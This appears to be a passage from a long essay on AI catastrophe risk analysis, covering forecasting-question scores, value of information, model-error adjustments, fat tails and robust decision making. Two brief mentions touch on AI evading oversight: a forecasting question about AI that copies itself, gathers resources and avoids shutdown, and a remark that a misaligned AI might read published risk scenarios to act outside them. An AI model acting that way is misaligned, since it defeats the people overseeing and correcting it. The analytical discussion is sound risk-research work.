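With logarithms to base 10, a "yes" moves Alice by 0.0080 and a "no" by 0.0027, so the question scores 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. FRI then divides by the highest score any question could have, which belongs to an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen:

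Maximum = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For Alice this is 0.217, so her question scores 2.1% of the maximum.

The division makes a big difference when probabilities are low. Without it, a move from 15% to 18% counts about nine times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%. With it, the second move counts about six times as much as the first.

FRI calls the score "value of information", but "informativeness" is a better name because the score doesn't take any decision into account. It is Shannon's measure, which Howard criticized with his whale steak example for ignoring the consequences of events.

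### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the score to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of accurate short-term forecasts. In interviews of about an hour, each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events at successive dates that would raise that probability a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of extinction along each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

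Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers shortlisted 13 questions, mostly based on these quick ratings, and asked the same people to spend about 20 minutes on each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). The top score, 6.3% of the maximum, was for a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without provoking an effective response. The highest-scoring popular question, about whether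 OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

The ninefold figure deserves less weight than its p-value suggests. It compares a shortlist with questions that people had chosen for their popularity, so it is weak evidence about the average of the 75. The researchers also included two questions chosen at random from the bottom half of their list. One of these, on whether AI would buy goods and services by itself, scored 0.02%, worse than most of the popular questions.

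One superforecaster also had a large effect on the averages. The top-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. Its average score was 3.6%, but this forecaster's score was 25%. The forecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Without that answer, the question's average would be about 0.5%, and the average for all the interview questions due by 2030 would fall by about a third. No difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant.

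The eight superforecasters who rated the questions were also unusual. None put the chance of extinction above 1%, and their average was 0.25%. The study also surveyed 11 experts, who averaged 17%, but only four to six of them rated each question, and they saw only two of the ten popular ones. They ranked one of those two, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, third out of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it second from bottom. If the experts had rated all ten, the questions from the interviews might have had a much smaller lead.

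People's estimates also moved for reasons unrelated to the questions. When seven of the superforecasters did another exercise some months later, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which took the group's average to 0.94%. So the study supports asking experts what would change their minds before choosing what to research, but its ranking of the questions is not very useful.

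### Eight weeks of argument

In its other project, in April and May 2023, FRI looked for questions that would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. In an earlier tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters had hardly changed either side's views. For the new project, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

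The two groups were forecasting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The table shows each group's median probability of catastrophe under each answer to some of the questions, all due to be settled by 2030.

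| Question | Worried, if yes | Worried, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Do respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk? | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Do superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
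| Do major powers go to war? | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Does US economic growth average more than 4%? | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about evaluators, which named the testing organisation METR, was the best for narrowing the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The reduction is so small because, as the table shows, the worried group's estimate stays above 20% and the sceptics' stays at or below 1% whatever METR finds.

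The sceptics had little reason to expect a different result, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The catastrophe could also still happen in the 70 years after a question is answered in 2030.

Part of the disagreement was about timing and definitions. Asked whether AI would do severe damage over the next thousand years, including halving the population or making most people's lives miserable, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A forecasting question can settle a factual premise,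 but two people who mean different things by "catastrophe" need to notice that before they pay for research.

Some of the highest-scoring questions are ones that nobody can usefully research. For example, each group expected to revise its estimate a lot if people it respected changed their minds by 2030, presumably because those people would have learned something new. A developer would do better to investigate what those people might learn.

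The forecasts also don't show what an event would cause. Most participants seem to have asked themselves what a "yes" would imply about the world in 2030. If governments passed strict AI laws, for example, that might suggest AI had become alarming, so a forecaster could raise their risk estimate even if they believed the laws themselves reduced the risk.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030. One of them concerned AI's skill at forecasting, and the worried group gave a 33% chance of a "yes" while the sceptics gave 19%. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), FRI reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters. Dominus questions what the scores behind this claim measure. On FRI's benchmark, forecasters see the current market price for some questions, and by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price.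 Two forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores whether or not either has any skill.

Settling the dispute would hardly change forecasts of catastrophe. The median forecast among worried participants would have been 26% after a "yes" and 21% after a "no". Among sceptics, it would have been 0.2% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no".

More recent surveys have mostly been about how likely the dangers are. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Those outcomes could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or serious intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A funder can learn from a list like this which dangers experts consider likely, but not which finding would change the experts' estimates.

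### Informativeness and the switch point

The developer in the worked example adds safeguards if its average estimate of p is above 0.5%. The estimate is now 0.67%, based on a 30% chance of the bad case. Suppose the developer can answer one of three questions before deciding whether to add safeguards.

The first row of the table is about whether investigators will catch attackers using an easy route to the catastrophe. There is an 8% chance that they will, which would prove the bad case. If they don't, the chance of the bad case falls to 24%. The second row is a rough study that will move the chance of the bad case to either 40% or 20%, each equally likely. The last row is perfect information about which case applies.

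| What the developer learns | p after a "yes" | p after a "no" | Informativeness (% of maximum) | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether investigators catch attackers | 2% | 0.55% | 2.0% | $0 |
| The result of the rough study | 0.86% | 0.48% | 0.7% | $0.8 million |
| Which case applies | 2% | 0.1% | 13.1% | $22.4 million |

The question about the attackers is worth nothing to the developer, even though it is almost three times as informative as the rough study and catching them would triple the developer's estimate. Whatever the answer, p stays above the 0.5% switch point, so the developer keeps the safeguards. The rough study changes the estimate much less, but half the time it lowers p to just below the switch point, and dropping the safeguards then saves $1.6 million.

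The score also understates the value of the best question in the table. Learning which case applies is worth as much as perfect information about p, but it gets only 13% of the maximum. This is because FRI's maximum is the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will actually happen, which the developer doesn't need to know to choose well.

The same question can be worth answering for one group and not for another. Suppose a government would fund a safety programme only if the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were above 0.5%. The worried group would want the programme whatever METR found. The median sceptic would oppose it now but support it after a "yes" from METR, even though that answer would barely narrow the gap between the groups. If the threshold were 0.05%, both groups would already support the programme and would not need to resolve their disagreement. One of the sceptics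 took roughly this view, arguing that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

FRI's interviews would need only a small change to help with a decision. The interviewer could state the switch point and ask which events would move the expert's estimate across it. The answer also has to arrive before the decision, so a developer choosing safeguards this year cannot use a question that will be settled in 2050. Nobody should plan to rely on a question that only a million deaths would settle.

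### One average, two worlds

The developer's 0.67% does not match the risk in either of the cases the developer thinks possible. "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay, made a similar point about Carlsmith's six premises. If an analyst replaces each single probability with a range and multiplies the ranges, most of the possible worlds have a risk below the average, and a minority of very dangerous ones pull the average up.

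In the discussion that followed, the essay's author compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of burning down each year. The buyer would take out expensive insurance. Then a builder mentions that an electrician named Smith wired some of the houses badly. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should rewire or sell a house that Smith wired, but wouldn't need the expensive insurance for any other house. So the buyer should first find out who did the wiring, which would have seemed pointless to someone who knew only the 10% figure.

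A critic replied that these "worlds" make sense only if each has an objective chance of disaster, as a biased coin has an objective chance of landing heads. It is unclear whether a house fire or an AI catastrophe has such a chance. If not, what the buyer knows about Smith is just more evidence about whether the house will burn down, and the buyer should combine all the evidence into one probability.

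The critic is right about a single choice for the coming year. If the builder's figures average 10%, there is an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring, and the expected loss from fire this year is the same as before. Likewise, the developer needs only the 0.67% figure to see that it should add the safeguards now.

But the single number is not enough for anyone who can learn something before choosing, or who faces the risk for several years. A buyer who treats every year as an independent 10% risk will calculate a 41% chance of a fire within five years. If the buyer considers the two kinds of house separately, the chance is 22%, because most of the risk is in a few houses that would probably burn early. One year without a fire lowers the next year's risk from 10% to 6%. This reasoning doesn't require objective chances, since whether Smith did the wiring is an ordinary fact that the buyer can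 check.

The average also doesn't show how valuable research would be. Perfect information about p would be worth a lot to a developer that thinks p is either 0.1% or 2%, but nothing to one that is sure p is 0.67%, even if both have the same average. Waiting would be a poor substitute for research. If a developer went ten years without safeguards and no catastrophe occurred, the probability that p is 2% would fall only from 30% to 26%, which is still too high to justify dropping safeguards.

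## Errors in the model and pathways it leaves out

The developer in the worked example knows there are two cases and has a probability for each. A real analysis can also contain a mistake nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much the possibility of a mistake should add to the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

They argue that a report on a catastrophe really gives its probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then:

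P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the report very convincing and gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's overall probability, making it about a thousand times the report's estimate. The same adjustment would make no practical difference to an estimate of 10%.

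### How often analyses are wrong

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they used figures from other fields. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug in about 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

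The formula requires the probability of a flaw serious enough to make the estimate unreliable. Most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding and copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. The retraction rate is probably the closest match, although many badly flawed papers are never retracted.

Checking the arithmetic finds only some flaws. Ord and colleagues distinguish calculation mistakes from inadequate models and inadequate background theories. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. Repeating his calculation would have given the same wrong answer.

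### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on two particle colliders that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, mainly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

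In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why P(X | not A) is so hard to estimate.

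The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. Its safety analysis used three arguments, each of which applied if the one before it failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

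Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought it insufficient. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the argument was flawed and a disaster occurred had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without causing a disaster, but this is weak evidence that the risk was below their limit, because the same result would have been almost certain even if the risk had been far above it.

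Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper contrasts this with a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong. Those rates are probably too high, since the paper bases them partly on the same small statistical errors in journals. But the objection would hold even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, which is still vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

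### Does the argument prove too much?

Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is close to zero, there is hardly any room below it. This is their reply to the possible objection that a flaw might just as well make the true risk lower than the estimate. But a possible flaw raises the probability of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would seem more likely without the argument behind the estimate. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. You may have misunderstood how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but you have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's chance of winning stays tiny.

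This also helps answer the complaint that the reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous. It is also possible to reduce the chance of a flaw. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. This holds only if the arguments are independent, and two analyses that rely on the same theory can fail together.

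The argument for raising a report's very low risk estimate to allow for errors in its model could itself be wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is a 90% chance that readers should accept that figure and a 10% chance that they should raise it to one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about AI, that a large enough imagined harm could justify banning almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply is fair for AI as a whole, since even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave 0.12%. But an analysis of a single product could easily produce a much smaller probability.

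### Larger stakes need a more trustworthy model

Suppose the developer commissions an analysis that puts p at one in a million. If the analysis is flawed, p is 2%. Let f be the chance of a flaw:

p = (1 − f) × 0.0001% + f × 2%

The switch point is 0.5%, and p reaches it when f, the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, is 25%. A developer that thinks f is lower than that can leave the safeguards out, and f is probably below 25% for most competent analyses. But the margin is much smaller than the estimate of one in a million makes it look, because that estimate is 5,000 times below the switch point.

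If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, and the safeguards still cost $40 million a year, the switch point falls to 0.005%. Leaving out the safeguards is then the better choice only if f is below about 0.25%. That threshold is within the range of 0.1% to 1% that Ord and colleagues took from retractions, so an ordinary level of reliability is no longer clearly enough.

A more precise analysis would hardly help. If the analysts lowered their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the largest acceptable chance of a flaw would barely change. An independent check could help much more. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the developer should buy the safeguards against the $1 trillion catastrophe. If a second team's work cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, p would fall to about 0.002% and the developer could do without them.

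The result also depends on the assumption that p is 2% if the analysis is wrong. If p were only 0.4% in that case, the safeguards against the $10 billion catastrophe would not be justified, however likely the analysis was to be wrong. So the developer should estimate both what it would believe p to be without the analysis and the chance that the analysis is wrong.

The economist and philosopher Brian Hill argues that high stakes require confidence for a different reason. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a governor and an urn of a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue, and advisers estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet pays the governor $10,000 if the ball drawn is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. The governor trusts the advisers, values this bet at about $9,990 and takes it.

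A large bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Anyone who maximizes expected value with one fixed set of probabilities must take both bets or neither. But with $1 billion at risk, Hill's governor relies only on what is certain, and that leaves open a 1% chance of red. At that probability, the large bet has an expected loss of $100,000, so the governor refuses it.

Hill represents confidence as a series of ranges, each inside the next. For example, data on a reactor part might give 95% confidence that its chance of failure is between 0.02% and 0.05%, and 99% confidence that it is between 0.005% and 0.065%. The higher the stakes, the wider the range the decision-maker must use. In the version Hill studies most closely, the decision-maker then finds each option's lowest expected value over that range and chooses the option for which it is highest.

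In the developer's case, the largest acceptable chance of a flaw fell because the harm grew but the cost of the safeguards did not. If both had grown a hundredfold, the largest acceptable chance would have stayed at 25%. Hill's rule can require more confidence even when both grow by the same factor. A standard objection is that people who depart from ordinary probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that people can avoid such losses without offering the same odds at every stake. For example, someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls has at least ten black ones might pay more than 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if a black ball is drawn, but refuse to pay more than $100,000 for the same bet with a $1 million prize.

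However, this version of the rule does not account for how likely the different values in a range are. If the stakes require using every p from one in a million to 2%, the developer will buy the safeguards whether the chance of a flaw is 20% or 0.2%. Somebody also has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill treats this as a matter of attitude rather than fact, so experts could supply the ranges and a regulator could choose between them. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley uses the approach to set insurers' prices and reserves.

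### Leaving room for unknown routes

An analysis can be sound in what it covers and still omit a route to the catastrophe. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

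Analysts can allow for omitted routes with a leak term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero. It is a probability reserved for everything that could cause the outcome without passing through the modelled steps. If the routes are independent:

p = 1 − (1 − modelled probability) × (1 − leak)

When the probabilities are small, the total is close to the sum of the probabilities of the modelled and missed routes. Suppose the developer has modelled five steps at 30% each and estimated p at 0.24%. If it has missed a route with a yearly probability of 0.3%, the true p is 0.54%, which is above the switch point. Refining the five steps would not have revealed the missed route.

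When records show how often something happens overall, an analyst can calculate the leak by subtraction, as with the criminals who broke into networks more often than the two modelled routes implied. For a catastrophe with no record, any estimate of the leak will be a guess, but the developer can work out how large it would have to be to change its choice, which here is about 0.26%. By leaving out the safeguards, the developer is therefore assuming that it has already modelled at least 48% of the risk, and few people who have tried to list the ways an AI system could cause harm would be confident of that.

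The omitted risk counts in favour of a safeguard only if the safeguard would block some of the missing routes. If the developer's safeguards prevent 80% of the modelled risk but none of the omitted risk, they save $19.2 million a year, which is less than their $40 million cost. They are worth it only if they also stop about 69% of the omitted risk. A filter on questions about viruses would not prevent theft of the whole system, but closer monitoring of all users might catch attacks that nobody had thought of.

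A leak term adds to an otherwise sound estimate, while the flawed-argument formula replaces one that may be worthless. Strong and Oakley's error terms can serve either purpose within a part of the model. An analyst who uses more than one of these methods should check that no missing route is counted twice.

### Fat tails

So far we have assumed that the catastrophe has a fixed cost, but a real one could do much more damage than expected. A distribution of damage has a fat tail if the probability of extreme damage falls only slowly as the damage grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of at least $1 billion in damage. The table compares two assumptions about how the probability falls above that level.

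| Size of damage | Expected yearly loss if tenfold damage is 10 times less likely | Expected yearly loss if tenfold damage is 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $23 million | $18 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $23 million | $1.8 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $23 million | $0.18 million |

With the fatter tail, every further tenfold range of damage adds another $23 million, so the total grows without limit unless there is a maximum possible damage. Safeguards that prevent 80% of the loss at every size would save $37 million a year if the analyst counted losses up to $100 billion, slightly less than their $40 million cost, but $55 million if the analyst counted losses up to $1 trillion. Whether they are worth buying therefore depends on where the analyst stops. With the thinner tail, the total never exceeds $20 million, so the safeguards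 are not worth buying at any stopping point.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a model can itself fatten the tail of the distribution, which means extreme outcomes get a higher probability. If an analyst knows the spread of a bell curve exactly, a result five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the spread is equally likely to be half as large or about a third larger, the chance of that same result is more than 100 times higher, although the overall variance is about the same. This is because the larger spread raises the chance by far more than the smaller spread lowers it. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about features such as the spread can leave a fat tail even after people have updated on the available data.

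Under his "dismal theorem", combining this with strong aversion to extreme losses can make the expected loss unlimited. Standard cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any measure that reduced the risk even slightly would seem worth any price. Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. But he agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

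Putting a limit on the damage makes the expected loss finite. At Righetti's value of a little over $8 million per death, killing everyone alive would cost about $66 quadrillion. If the table's fatter tail continued all the way to that figure, the expected loss would be about $180 million a year, and the safeguards would clearly be worth buying. Someone who also counts the loss of future generations would set the limit much higher. But most of the $180 million comes from damage above $1 trillion, where there are no data to show whether the probability keeps falling so slowly. A developer in this position needs to know whether anything would stop a bad incident from becoming a far worse one, and a more exact count of ordinary incidents would be of little help.

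### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

A leak term allows for missing scenarios without identifying them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each story's probability and cost. An agency would combine these estimates with estimates for past events, publish the result and commission another story.

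Carpenter and colleagues took the idea from a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their terrorism losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. In their AI version, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. The story must also include a point at which someone could have prevented the attack, so that it suggests a safeguard.

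The developer's omitted route has a yearly probability of 0.3% and an expected loss of $30 million a year. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, an analyst who relied only on past events, but had a 40% chance of thinking of that route anyway, would underestimate the expected yearly loss by $18 million on average.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent a scenario from being judged more probable because it is frightening. Writers have to make a disaster vivid, and underwriters who did not write it can more easily say that it would almost never happen. This works only if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, one exaggerated scenario could push the total over a limit and lead a regulator to ban a system needlessly.

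The underwriters' task would also be harder than the one in the terrorism exercise, which asks insurers mainly to estimate losses. The chance of a particular bomb exploding on a particular corner is practically zero, so a useful probability has to cover a group of similar attacks. If the groups for two scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as another round was worth the effort. They count the benefits of more accurate estimates, of any new safeguards the story suggests and of keeping options open. But greater accuracy can have value in their formula even if it changes no decision. The developer with an estimate of 0.24% would do better to look for scenarios that its safeguards could block, and stop once these added enough risk to justify spending the $40 million. If the search found very little, the developer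 would still have to judge how much the writers had missed. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what remains.

The proposal is still theoretical, and its mathematics assumes that the average loss from each kind of catastrophe is finite, which excludes the most extreme fat tails. It also treats catastrophes as arriving at random, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and do something they don't include. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though that would make it harder for outsiders to find gaps in the set.

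## Choosing without agreed probabilities

The developer's case for safeguards depends on a 30% chance that p is 2%. Suppose one board member puts that chance at 5% and another at 60%, and no study can settle the matter this year. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. The worried and sceptical forecasters described earlier were in much the same position after eight weeks of argument. People in this position can still make some choices well, because many decisions do not require a full set of probabilities.

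### Six levels of analysis

In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), Paté-Cornell described six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty and asked when the most elaborate one is worth using. The table draws on Abrahamsson's account of these levels in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002).

| Level | What the analyst works out | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What could go wrong | Whether to take a precaution that is cheap and obviously sensible, or to ban a hazard outright |
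| 1 | The largest possible loss | Choices that depend only on that loss |
| 2 | The worst loss that is reasonably plausible | Whether a design can cope with bad conditions |
| 3 | A best estimate, such as the mean or the likeliest value | Whether benefits exceed costs, if the estimate is a fair one |
| 4 | One probability distribution of losses | Whether the chance of exceeding a limit is small enough |
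| 5 | A family of distributions that keeps chance separate from ignorance | Whether research could reduce the uncertainty, and where to aim it |

Level 1 is seldom useful because, as Abrahamsson points out, someone can always imagine a further event that makes the worst case worse. Level 2 avoids this problem, and fire safety engineers rely on it heavily, but it is a bad way to choose between hazards. Suppose one hazard costs about $50 million a year on average and could plausibly cost $60 million, while another costs $10 million on average but could plausibly cost $100 million. A regulator who ranked them by plausible upper bound would tackle the second hazard before the first, even though the first does five times as much damage on average.

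Level 3 can mislead the developer. If the developer used the most likely value of p instead of the mean, it would leave out the safeguards. Level 4 combines the probability of a catastrophe in each case with the developer's uncertainty about which case applies. Level 5 keeps the two separate. The developer needs Level 5 only if it is considering paying for research, because a study can reduce its uncertainty about p but cannot reveal whether an attack will happen.

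Moving up the levels does not guarantee a more reliable answer. When several European teams analysed the same chemical plant, their results varied enormously because they had chosen different methods, models and assumptions. Abrahamsson writes that comparing a result with a fixed limit is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless analysts describe such uncertainty. But describing it cautiously can produce a range too wide to compare usefully with a limit. When he calculated how much ammonia would reach a point 300 metres from a leaking tank, using only upper and lower bounds for inputs such as wind speed and hole size, the highest answer was more than 400 times the lowest.

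### The worked example without probabilities

Suppose the board agrees that p is either 0.1% or 2%, but refuses to say how likely each is. One old rule for such cases, from the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Another, from Savage, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been.

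| | Loss if p = 0.1% | Loss if p = 2% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| Safeguards | $42 million | $80 million | $80 million | $32 million |

Both rules favour the safeguards. So does treating the two cases as equally likely, which gives average losses of $105 million without safeguards and $61 million with them. The board can stop modelling if all its members give the bad case more than a 21% chance, because they will all favour the safeguards. The member who says 5% still disagrees, and would vote for the safeguards only after accepting one of the two rules or seeing new evidence.

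The example still relies on probabilities, because the $200 million is itself an average, 2% of $10 billion. In any actual year the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the rules give strange results when applied directly to those outcomes. The worst outcome is a catastrophe that the safeguards fail to prevent, which costs $10 billion without them and $10.04 billion with them. Under Wald's rule, the developer would therefore reject the safeguards at any price above zero. Under Savage's rule, it would pay up to $5 billion a year for them, however small p was, because its largest regret would be going without safeguards that would have worked. The rules give sensible results in the example only because someone has already estimated p in each case and the dispute is about which case applies.

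### Propose, test, revise

Most real problems have far more than two cases. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at the RAND Corporation, began working on such problems in the early 1990s while studying climate change and the economies of post-communist Europe. Their work led to a method called robust decision making, which they and Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* in 2003. Analysts using this method look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever happens, rather than asking what will happen.

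Analysts begin by proposing a policy, then use a computer model to see how it performs in many possible futures. They look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, revise the policy to address that weakness, and test it again. An analysis may include anywhere from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of cases (Farber, 2022, *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*).

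A version with six futures is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the developer doubts its estimates of both the harm and p, and decides that a policy fails if its regret is more than $30 million a year. The last column shows a revised policy, described below.

| Future | Regret without safeguards | Regret with safeguards | Regret with cancellable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, harm $5 billion | $0 | $36 million | $18 million |
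| p = 0.1%, harm $20 billion | $0 | $24 million | $12 million |
| p = 0.6%, harm $5 billion | $0 | $16 million | $16 million |
| p = 0.6%, harm $20 billion | $56 million | $0 | $0 |
| p = 2%, harm $5 billion | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| p = 2%, harm $20 billion | $280 million | $0 | $0 |

Going without safeguards fails in three futures, while adding them fails only in the one where the catastrophe is unlikely and causes comparatively small losses. If the developer could cancel the safeguards after six months on learning that p was 0.1%, it would save half their cost in that future, and the policy would no longer fail in any future. This improvement depends on a test that can identify the safer case, and such a test will sometimes be wrong.

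*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the cycle as continuing until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy. This is close to Phillips's stopping rule for requisite models, and under either rule people may settle too soon. The results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. If the developer had tolerated only $15 million of regret, no safeguards and ordinary safeguards would each have failed in three futures. The developer should choose that figure before seeing the results.

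RAND uses the method to help with planning for water, energy and coastal flooding. In climate policy, an early application compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both and neither across 1,611 possible futures. The combination held up well when judged by its largest regret and by the number of futures in which it had little regret. Planners in these fields can check their models against decades of records before using them to project the future, which is a big advantage over anyone modelling an AI catastrophe.

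### First attempts for AI

Drescher's *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* proposed in June 2026 that computers be used to test AI policies in this way. Drescher had not yet seen anyone do it. Several works from 2026 use the same reasoning without the simulations.

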